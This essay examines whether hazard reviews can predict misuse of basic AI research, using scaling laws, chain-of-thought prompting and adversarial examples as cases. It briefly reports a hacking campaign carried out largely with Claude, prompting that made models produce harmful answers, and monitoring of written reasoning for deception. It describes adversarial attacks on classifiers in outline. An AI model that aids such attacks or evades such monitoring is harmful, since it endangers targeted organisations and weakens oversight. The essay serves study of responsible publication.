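# Can Reviewers Foresee the Misuse of Basic AI Research?

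## What is a reviewer asked to predict?

A hazard review assesses, before publication, whether a research result could help someone cause harm. Some AI laboratories review their own papers this way, and some AI conferences ask authors to do it. The reviews cover dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but whose results could also be used to cause harm. The judgement is easier in principle for applied work, such as a tool that clones voices, than for basic research, which studies general methods or regularities without a particular application. A basic result may cause harm only in combination with models, tools or prices that do not yet exist, so the reviewer has to forecast those too.

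The British mathematician G. H. Hardy made a forecast of this kind in 1940, when he wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years. According to Skovsmose's *Hardy’s deep sigh*, Hardy reasoned that "real" mathematics, including advanced number theory, had no useful applications and so could do no harm. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, an encryption method that protects data using hard problems about prime numbers. RSA now underlies much of online banking, shopping and messaging, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). Armies can also use encryption to keep secrets.

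How wrong Hardy was depends on what exactly he forecast. Thirty-seven years is arguably "many years". And encryption mostly protects people, so the harm comes more from the mathematics that breaks ciphers than from the mathematics that builds them. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, which amounts to a hazard review of mathematics.

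### Who reviews, and what they can decide

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a Google statement from the same year. Google says it generally shares its research, but first reviews the risk of abuse. It weighs the scale of the benefit against the downside, and considers how unusual the result is and what could mitigate the harm.

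Conferences have mostly left it to authors to predict misuse. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a "broader impact statement" with each paper in 2020 and moved to a checklist in 2021. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for peer review, includes a completed checklist with a question on whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "N/A", as *ReviewGuard* does. A basic research paper that releases only a finding, with no model or dataset, has no safeguards to describe under this question. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for institutional vetoes, says that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks or set conditions on publication.

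A reviewer can clear a paper as it stands, ask for edits, delay it, release it in stages (as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019) or withhold it. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, describes several kinds of delay in its guidance for researchers. Authors can wait until defences are ready, or for an outside event such as a rival group nearing the same result. They can also announce a fixed release date, or a date on which they will reconsider.

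Editing also comes in degrees, because the finding, training data, model and code of a machine-learning project can be separated. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. After reviewing their own work, the researchers withheld the templates for generating the content but published the rest. They accept that attackers could reuse their method for identifying high-value targets. They argue that a market in such manipulation already exists, that defenders need the measurements more than attackers do, and that nobody can judge the problem's severity without those measurements.

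For basic research, there are often fewer of these options. If the contribution is a formula, or a way of wording a request to a model, the finding is the whole paper, so there is no template to remove and editing the paper comes close to withholding it.

### Five questions in one forecast

"Could this help someone cause harm?" reads as a single question. A reviewer who wants to answer it has to settle at least five.

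A reviewer may be asked to predict whether someone will use the result harmfully. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, describe the steps from a result to sustained misuse, with voice cloning as their example. Someone with bad intentions must first notice the capability and believe it can help them; a scammer may have to persuade a boss that it is worth the cost. Next, they must be able to deploy it, which depends on whom they can hire, how easily they can reproduce the system, and whether it fits into a scam they already run. They will then stop unless it is profitable. A capability that nobody has yet misused may be at any of these steps, so we can infer little from the lack of misuse so far about how close the harm is.

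A reviewer is asked to predict how harmful misuse would be, which depends partly on the attacker and partly on how far the method scales. A technique that fools thousands of people per hour of effort could do far more harm than one that fools a single person.

The period a forecast covers matters as much, and reviewers often leave it unstated. Hardy's forecast looks good over ten years and poor over fifty. In its draft questions for researchers, Partnership on AI asks them to imagine regretting publication one year on, and also asks how society will differ in twenty years because of the work. A reviewer could reasonably clear a paper on the one-year forecast and flag it on the twenty-year one.

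A reviewer is also asked to predict complements, which are the later models, tools, datasets or falls in price that a result needs before it can do harm. In cryptography, for example, GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) reported that twenty-one cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in November 2026 to advise researchers on disclosing advances. Anthropic had shared with several of them a new method of attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects beneath several encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs a large-scale quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. The group expected improvements to the attack in the near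 future but left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Although these specialists were judging a result in their own field with a single harmful use in view, they did not forecast whether the complements it needs would arrive.

Finally, a reviewer is asked to predict a paper's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what attackers do with the paper and what they would have done without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication helps most those attackers who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. These attackers are in a "Goldilocks zone" between those too weak to use the paper and those strong enough not to need it.

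Sources disagree about whether a decision to publish should take into account what other groups are likely to publish. Partnership on AI asks researchers how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave other groups' publications out of the decision and ask what decision one would want the whole field to take. If ten laboratories each reason that another will publish, all ten publish. That is a good argument for adopting their rule, but Partnership on AI's question is the right one for forecasting what one paper will change, because a rival that ignores the rule will publish regardless.

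Errors in these answers multiply. Suppose the reviewer fixes a period of five years and considers one particular misuse. The expected harm that publication adds is then roughly

*c × u × s × d*

where *c* is the probability that the complements arrive in time, *u* the probability that someone then uses the result harmfully, *s* the harm if they do, and *d* the share of that harm that would not have happened without the paper. With invented figures of 30%, 10%, $10 million and 20%, the answer is $60,000. Now let every one of those figures be too low by a factor of three. The true values are 90%, 30%, $30 million and 60%, and the answer becomes $4.86 million, 81 times as much. Threefold errors in the other direction give about $740.

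If the four errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical combined error would be nearer ninefold (independent errors add in quadrature on a logarithmic scale, so four threefold errors make 3²). But they are unlikely to be independent, because one cheap and capable new model could supply the missing complement, increase the number of people able to use the result, and raise the damage each of them can do. The same model might also let attackers work the result out for themselves, which would lower *d* and have the opposite effect.

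The formula also covers only one misuse. The full answer is the sum over every possible misuse, and any misuse the reviewer has not thought of counts as zero.

It also leaves out defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing a software flaw often helps security, since programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. By contrast, a researcher who published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003 found no simple and complete fix except replacing the lock system. So a reviewer has to predict the repair as well as the attack, and publishing may reduce harm overall.

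### Four outcomes

Whatever estimate the reviewer reaches, it has to end in a decision. Crossing that decision with the truth gives four outcomes.

| | Would contribute to serious misuse | Would not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged or withheld** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Cleared** | Miss | Correct clearance |

A miss is a result that a reviewer cleared and that later contributes to serious misuse. A false alarm is a result that a reviewer flagged or withheld although it would not have contributed to any. Misses are easier to find, because investigators may trace an attack back to a paper. But when a laboratory withholds a result and no harm follows, no one can tell from that outcome whether the reviewer prevented misuse or raised a false alarm.

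False alarms still do harm. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI's white paper on responsible publication, acknowledges that many of society's present advantages came from fundamental research with no obvious beneficial application, and that reviewers could mistake harmless work for dangerous work and discard it. Incentives also bias decisions both for and against publication. Academics need publications, and companies can gain a market by giving tools away. But it is also tempting to play safe, and a company may call a result dangerous to keep it from competitors, so a flag is weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

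### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting would improve the forecast. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the problem with waiting in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He wrote that early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know so little early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed them and scaled them up.

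A hazard review of basic research comes very early in this sequence, before there is a product to examine. Publication is also harder to undo than most of the cases Collingridge had in mind, because a government can redesign or restrict a technology late, at great expense, but nobody can recall a finding that thousands of people have read.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people can correct later, by keeping options open and avoiding dependence on any one technology. CIRG's advice on lattices is similar. The group could not say how far the attack would improve, so it recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Genus and Stirling add, in the forecaster's favour, that knowing about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without knowledge of the particular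 technology. For example, a reviewer might know what has usually followed the release of attack code without knowing what will follow this release. But it is hard to say which class a new kind of basic result belongs to.

### Can foresight be trained?

People who disagree about publishing often disagree about parts of the forecast. Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledge that some people value openness in itself, but they trace most of the dispute to three kinds of belief. The first is about risks, both of misuse and of secrecy concentrating control of AI in a few rich groups and nations. The second is about whether holding a result back achieves anything if someone else will release it, though even a short delay may give defenders time. The third is about future needs. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to build review procedures early, even if present papers do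 not require them. That expectation was speculative in 2019, but it is much harder to argue that the need is far off now that Anthropic and OpenAI's models have found flaws in working cryptography.

Partnership on AI's white paper is hopeful about foresight. It describes anticipation as a "muscle" that grows with exercise, though it accepts that many researchers feel ill-equipped and will not catch everything. To keep their predictions from becoming boilerplate, it asks authors to focus on the marginal capability their paper adds. For example, all work that improves facial recognition carries a risk of abusive surveillance, so an author can cite an existing discussion of that risk and write about what is new. The white paper also recommends matching the effort to the size of the contribution.

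This argument has two weak points, and the white paper partly acknowledges both. First, a small advance can push a technology past a tipping point into widespread use, so the size of a contribution is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Partnership on AI would send such cases to a separate panel of experts from several disciplines. Second, reviewers may not improve with practice. People get better at forecasting when they learn how their forecasts turned out, but reviewers may not find out for decades, or ever if they withheld the paper. The white paper warns against treating review as a "one-shot" effort.

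Partnership on AI makes its plainest concession in a footnote about gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train most modern AI models by adjusting a model's internal numbers in small steps that reduce its error. It writes that a new gradient descent technique is so far from applications that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many", whereas a system for predicting people's socio-economic behaviour has a much narrower range of uses. A reviewer can still answer the question about marginal capability for a paper on such a technique, by establishing quite precisely that it makes training, say, a tenth cheaper. But that doesn't help the reviewer predict who will use the technique or what they will train with it.

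## Did scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting look hazardous when they were published?

Scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting were about as far from any particular application as a new gradient descent technique. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, amount of training data or training computation. Chain-of-thought prompting shows a language model examples that include intermediate steps, so that it writes such steps before its own answer. Developers of the most capable AI systems now rely on both. The two results stand out only because they turned out to matter, so they don't show how often basic results do. But their authors and some readers wrote down what they expected at the time.

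### What the scaling papers reported

The earlier work came from the Chinese search company Baidu, where Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. They cut each dataset into samples, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each sample. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time and covered translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. In all four areas, once there was enough data, error followed a power law:

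*E = α × m^β*

Here *E* is the error, *m* is the number of training examples, *α* is a constant, and *β* is a negative exponent that sets how steeply error falls as *m* grows. The measured exponents were between about −0.35 and −0.07. Theorists had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, so error fell more slowly with extra data than they expected.

Language models improved most slowly as data was added. Going by the measured exponents, halving the error takes about 9 times as much data for image classification (−0.309) and about 36,000 times as much for predicting words (−0.066). The comparison is rough because the two measures of error differ, but Hestness and colleagues also concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. Better model designs reduced the error but didn't make it fall faster with more data. In 2017, this paper would have given a reviewer little reason to guess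 that language models would be the first kind of AI to raise serious concerns about misuse.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied language models alone and added model size and training computation to the analysis. Their measure of error is the loss. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a text, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average over the text. If developers choose the best model size and have enough data, the loss *L* depends on training computation *C* as

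*L = (C₀ / C)^0.05*

where *C₀* is a fitted constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second, kept up for a day.) Multiplying the computation by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times as much.

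| Training computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss by the formula | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

It is hard to see a hazard in this table. Raising the typical probability a model gives the right token from 15% to 19% makes it cost ten times as much to train, and the formula does not show what the more expensive model can do that the cheaper one cannot.

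Kaplan and colleagues also expected their formula to break down at some scale. In the most efficient way of training they found, ten times the computation called for only about twice the data. But their separate law for data implied that having so little data would limit performance, so loss should eventually fall only as computation to the power −0.03, while the main formula had it falling as computation to the power −0.05. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a trillion tokens of text. The researchers expected the breakdown at or before that point, though they thought each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the best performance that Transformers, the design behind modern language models, could reach.

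"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and conjectured that performance would level off at roughly a trillion, where two of its predicted trends contradicted each other. A reviewer who took the conjecture seriously would have expected performance to keep improving until models were almost 700 times larger, then plateau. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase data about as fast as model size, which removed the contradiction and this reason to expect a plateau.

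Neither paper discusses misuse. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to a warning when they wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, where a steady total doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. They presented this possibility as a question for further research, not as a risk. The people they thanked for discussions and comments on drafts included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both already worked on the risks of advanced AI, so the omission probably doesn't mean that nobody near the paper had thought about such risks. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages only the year before because of concerns about misuse, but a fitted curve lacks the obvious misuses of a text generator.

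### How a curve can affect what others build

A scaling law could still matter by making large training runs a less risky investment. It lets a laboratory estimate what loss a bigger model will reach before spending millions of dollars to train it.

Hestness and colleagues presented predictable scaling as a benefit. They contrasted the search for better model designs, which depends on "unreliable epiphany", with the safer course of adding data and computation. They suggested that predictable curves could guide decisions about how much to expand both and help chip designers anticipate demand. The curves could also inform anyone deciding whether to enter the field.

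The curve does seem to have had this effect inside OpenAI. *Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, quotes an account by Anthropic, whose founders include several of the scaling-law researchers. According to that account, the results partly justified the effort to train GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. This is good evidence that a scaling law can persuade people to build large models, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing one, because the people it persuaded already had the results.

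The argument that publication mattered appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published in 2020, after GPT-3, and has since revised. It quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought neural networks took so long to succeed because the field had the ideas but lacked data, computation and "conviction". A published scaling law gives rivals reason to believe that scaling up will work.

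If that is right, a scaling law is hard to include in the estimate of expected harm. A paper describing an attack mostly changes the figures for one misuse, whereas a scaling law makes complements such as larger models more likely to arrive for many misuses at once, including those that nobody has thought of. A reviewer could see that the total expected harm might be large but have no way to calculate it.

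### Who saw the stakes early?

Gwern anticipated a good deal in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that GPT-3 was expensive for a machine-learning project but cheap for governments, armies and large companies. GPT-3's scaling curves had not flattened, its design was already out of date, and Gwern expected developers to build models 100 or 1,000 times the size. Gwern also thought AI researchers had no coherent account of why GPT-3 was possible or which achievements should cause alarm, so their reassurances were uninformative.

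Gwern's forecast of how people would react was much worse. In the essay, Gwern judged it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". A few months after GPT-3, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to compete but "lack a vision". By December 2020 DeepMind had produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, but it did not announce Gopher for another year. Outsiders could judge DeepMind's beliefs only from its publications, which were a year behind. In October 2025 Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

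Even the technical forecast relied partly on hindsight. Gwern admits to having suspected, before GPT-3, that the curves had begun to bend. Gwern also answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anybody had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, the most striking of which was learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The essay puts GPT-3's loss at about half that of GPT-2, but it appears to measure GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in nats, a larger unit. With both in nats, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.7, or roughly a quarter. Nobody knew how to predict from a drop of that size what new things a model could do.

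Sceptics also had a reasonable case. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished essay in reply to the enthusiasts, pointed out that their argument rested on a single premise, that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Later models have proved the enthusiasts right, but the essay described the evidence of the time fairly. Someone reviewing the OpenAI paper in January 2020 could not even make that comparison, because GPT-3 did not appear until four months later. To flag the paper, the reviewer would have had to accept a theory that most of the field dismissed. A reviewer willing to flag papers based on one unpopular theory would have to do the same for others, most of which would be wrong.

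### Was it a mistake to publish the scaling results?

*Just Pivot to AI* argues that while the power of scaling was still a secret, doing anything that might convince more people of it was extremely risky and "very unethical". On this view, the harm came from drawing more competitors into a race, regardless of what any of them later built.

The best reply is in the same post, whose author believes that people knew looser versions of the idea well before 2019. Earlier papers support this. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for four areas more than two years before the OpenAI paper. They cite 2001 work by Banko and Brill, who trained language systems on up to a billion words and appear to have found a power law too. Kaplan and colleagues mention another group's paper, which appeared as they were finishing their own and made similar predictions about the effects of model size and data.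 All of this work would have stayed public if OpenAI had withheld its paper.

OpenAI's paper added a scaling law for computation and recommended using most of any extra computation to train much larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that this advice favoured size too heavily. So part of what was new in the paper was wrong, though it pushed developers towards spending more.

However, laboratories could know about the result without believing it. Baidu's paper had been public for more than two years when OpenAI, not Baidu, trained GPT-3. *Just Pivot to AI* complains that many laboratories did not act on the public proof, and that it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers. This weakens the charge against the paper. If large laboratories could read the formula for almost three years and remain unconvinced, the formula did less to start a race than the products did, and the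 objection applies better to the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) traced nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that access to computation was a significant barrier to building one, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3's abilities sped developers up. According to the summary by Rethink Priorities, which published the study, the first better model (Gopher) came seven months after GPT-3's publication, and the first successful and openly available replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a companion post, explains that until then groups had mostly obtained such models through their own incremental research, not by copying GPT-3 or downloading a released model.

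Cottier also roughly estimated how much particular disclosures would help. Publishing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 would save an imitator about 8% of the computation, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. If OpenAI had released its training code, the volunteer group EleutherAI might have finished its own large model two months sooner, and Meta two weeks sooner. These are one researcher's estimates, with wide ranges, but it is plausible that such details help groups that can follow but not lead, and do little for rich laboratories. This pattern fits the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

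This suggests that editing a paper like GPT-3's would have delayed the strongest competitors by weeks. Concealing the model's existence might have delayed them longer, since Cottier found that publicity mattered. But DeepMind may already have been well into that work, because seven months is a short time to plan and train a model of Gopher's size. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for the scaling laws. Given the earlier papers and the slow response, their publication probably changed the timing of the race by months at most, though its effect on who joined is harder to judge.

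### Eight worked examples

Chain-of-thought prompting looked even more innocent. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Google wrote out solutions to eight simple arithmetic problems and placed them in front of a new question, without training the model. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model shown only questions and answers replied 27, while one shown worked solutions wrote out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got it right.

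Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained specially for the task. PaLM did not improve on problems that need only one step.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. When they had a smaller Google model, LaMDA, write a row of dots in place of the steps, it did no better than with ordinary prompting, so extra computation alone was not the cause. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Because the model had to write the steps in words before answering, the method was unlikely to be a trick that worked only for arithmetic, and they suggested that it might apply, at least in principle, to "any task that humans can solve via language".

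Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting produced gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, although in their own results PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. Most models below 10 billion parameters gave worse answers when they wrote out steps. A reviewer who tried the method on a small model would have seen it fail, and might have concluded that it would stay confined to the few companies able to run large ones. Wei and colleagues also listed the cost of running large models as a limitation.

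### What the checklist asked and what the authors answered

The chain-of-thought paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 with a completed checklist, which included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. They ticked "Yes" and wrote, "We don't expect negative societal impacts as a direct result" of the paper's contributions. They added only one concern, that a model's written reasoning is not always factual.

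The answer is defensible, because a worked solution to an arithmetic problem doesn't directly harm anyone. But the question was about potential impacts, and the word "direct" excluded every harm that needs a later model or a person with bad intentions, which is nearly every harm basic research can lead to. NeurIPS (2022) also allowed technical reviewers and area chairs to flag papers for ethics review, but a paper on school arithmetic would have given them little reason to do so.

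"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" could have given a more useful answer based on its own findings. It notes that ordinary prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do, and asks what other prompting methods might add. A developer could therefore test a model with ordinary prompts, find it incapable of something dangerous, release it, and learn a year later that users can get more out of it by changing the prompt. GPT-3 was already on sale when the paper came out, and chain-of-thought prompting raised its GSM8K score from 15.6% to 46.9% with no change to the model. The paper could have said that its method may invalidate earlier safety tests of large models, without forecasting anything about biology or hacking.

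By 2023, other researchers had found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks models to think step by step, made them more likely to produce undesirable answers to harmful questions and on tests of stereotyping, and that the problem grew with model size. The experiment needed only models that existed in 2022. A reviewer who asked for it then would have learned about these harms, but not about the uses that worry developers most today.

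### How soon would someone else have found it?

Without Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting, someone else would probably have found the technique soon. Wei and colleagues trace solving word problems through written steps to work by Ling and colleagues in 2017. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K and trained GPT-3 on its written solutions. Later that year Nye and colleagues showed that language models were better at predicting a computer program's output if they first wrote out the intermediate results on a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues then showed that a large model needs only a few examples to do this, with no special training.

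In May 2022, four months after Wei and colleagues first posted their paper, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting works without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

These finds are not all independent. The scratchpad paper shares an author with the chain-of-thought paper, and Kojima and colleagues were building on Wei and colleagues. The finds show that others were close to the idea in 2022, but only the work at OpenAI is good evidence that a separate group would have reached it. Still, thousands of people were typing prompts into GPT-3 by then, and discovering the method required nothing more than that. It is hard to believe that the discovery would have taken even another year. Withholding the paper would also have been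 unlikely to keep the method secret for long, since anyone who heard it described in one sentence could use it.

### From prompts to reasoning models

Developers soon began training models to write out steps well, instead of only prompting them to do so. Wei and colleagues cite an early method, STaR, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on those that reach the right answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and by the end of that year all the leading developers had reasoning models. Written reasoning also became useful for safety, because developers can monitor it for signs of deception or harmful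 plans. Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this use when they called it an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that it could. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both systems could reason at length, so the need for these safeguards may seem to trace back to the eight arithmetic problems used to demonstrate chain-of-thought prompting in 2022.

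Chain-of-thought prompting did contribute to later capabilities, but it is difficult to say how much of them came from reasoning and how much from scale. Even in arithmetic, the effects are hard to separate, because the prompting helped PaLM much only in its larger versions.

| GSM8K score | Ordinary prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
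| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Compared with the 62-billion-parameter model under ordinary prompting, a larger model alone adds 8 points, written steps alone add 20, and the two together add 47. About 19 of those 47 points, or two fifths of the gain, come only from the combination. When the smallest model is the baseline, written steps alone slightly lower the score, and more than three quarters of the total gain comes from the combination. The prompting paper therefore has no fixed share of the credit. In 2022 its value depended on how large a model the user had, and scaling laws had encouraged developers to build large ones.

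In biology, other factors also contributed. The 2025 systems had more and better training data than PaLM, and ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run programs. Scale and data probably account for most of such a system's knowledge, while reasoning helps it plan an experiment or work out why one failed. Wei and colleagues' results loosely fit this division. Writing out intermediate steps raised the largest PaLM model's score from 49% to 65% on questions that involve working out a date, but only from 78% to 80% on a test of everyday knowledge. The companies assessed finished systems, so their decisions do not show what would have happened without reasoning.

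Those safeguards don't make either paper a miss either, because a miss requires serious misuse and both companies were acting to prevent it. A better candidate for a miss emerged in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. The group used a large model that could reason, so both lines of research contributed in a loose sense, but so did almost every advance in language modelling since 2017. If other researchers would have found chain-of-thought prompting within a year, the attackers would very likely have had much the same tool by late 2025 without the paper. Its publication may still have affected when such tools arrived, and so how long defenders had to prepare.

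## How did early judgements of attack techniques, image generators and GPT-2 turn out?

Misuse should be easier to foresee for a method that fools classifiers or a program that can write fake news than for a scaling law, because the harmful use is more obvious. Several people published forecasts about such methods and programs, and by 2026 there was enough evidence to check them.

### Adversarial examples

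In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make an image classifier fail by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. AlexNet, then one of the best-known classifiers, classified every altered picture in one of their illustrations as an ostrich. Random changes caused far fewer errors. A network still correctly classified about half of a set of handwritten digits that noise had made almost illegible to people, but none of the adversarial set.

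Szegedy and colleagues treated adversarial examples as a puzzle about how networks learn. They asked how the examples could confuse a network that does well on pictures it has never seen. They also used the examples to improve training, cutting a small network's error on digits from about 1.6% to below 1.2% by adding them to the training data. They did not mention attackers. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a faster way to produce the examples, and again used them to improve training.

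One of the 2013 results clearly mattered for security, because it meant that an attacker might not need access to a company's classifier to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digit images in half and trained a network on each half. Images altered to fool one network raised the other's error from about 2% to 6%, and to 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes. Random noise of the larger size gave an error of under 3%. A reviewer could have pointed out the risk from the paper's own figures, without forecasting anything.

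By 2018 many researchers did expect attacks. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They warned that attackers could crash self-driving cars by showing them adversarial examples, such as a subtly altered stop sign, and expected attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems to become more common. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, stolen models or corrupted training data.

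In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues cited 70 papers that treated resistance to small changes as a form of security. They argued that the papers defending against such changes mostly studied toy games unconnected to any real threat. One of their counterexamples was a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector. Viewers don't mind obvious cropping, so the pirate has no reason to make the changes invisible. Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on both of the early papers, also co-wrote this one.

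### What attackers did instead

The sceptics were closer to the truth. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. (The gradients of the title are the calculus behind most of the research attacks.)

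They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. In those 100, the phishers had mostly blurred, cropped or restyled logos and company names, or left them out. Tricks like these require no knowledge of machine learning, and phishers have used them against text-recognition software for decades.

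Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't be certain, because only the attacker knows how a page was made. Their sample could also miss the best attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A really good adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would never reach an analyst. But the database search and the companies' own priorities support the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that calculating an adversarial example takes far fewer resources than engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, and that criminals already have plenty of other attacks that get past detectors.

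Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the 2022 paper. The two are compatible if the warning is read as a list of what attackers could do, but in it he and his co-authors also said what they expected to become typical.

Little had changed by 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient-based attacks as impractical against the systems that watch networks for intruders, because outsiders can't see inside the deployed model or query it freely. *Position* (2025), a paper about defences with mathematical guarantees, disagrees about AI in general. It calls adversarial examples "a clear and present danger" and expects the risk to grow as companies put models where people have a reason to manipulate them. That may happen, but people have predicted it since at least 2018, and no criminal appears to have used an adversarial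 example to crash a self-driving car.

If a reviewer had cleared the 2013 paper because they expected no misuse soon, that decision would look sound thirteen years later. Flagging the paper in 2018 would probably have been a false alarm, although leading experts would have supported it.

### Prompt injection

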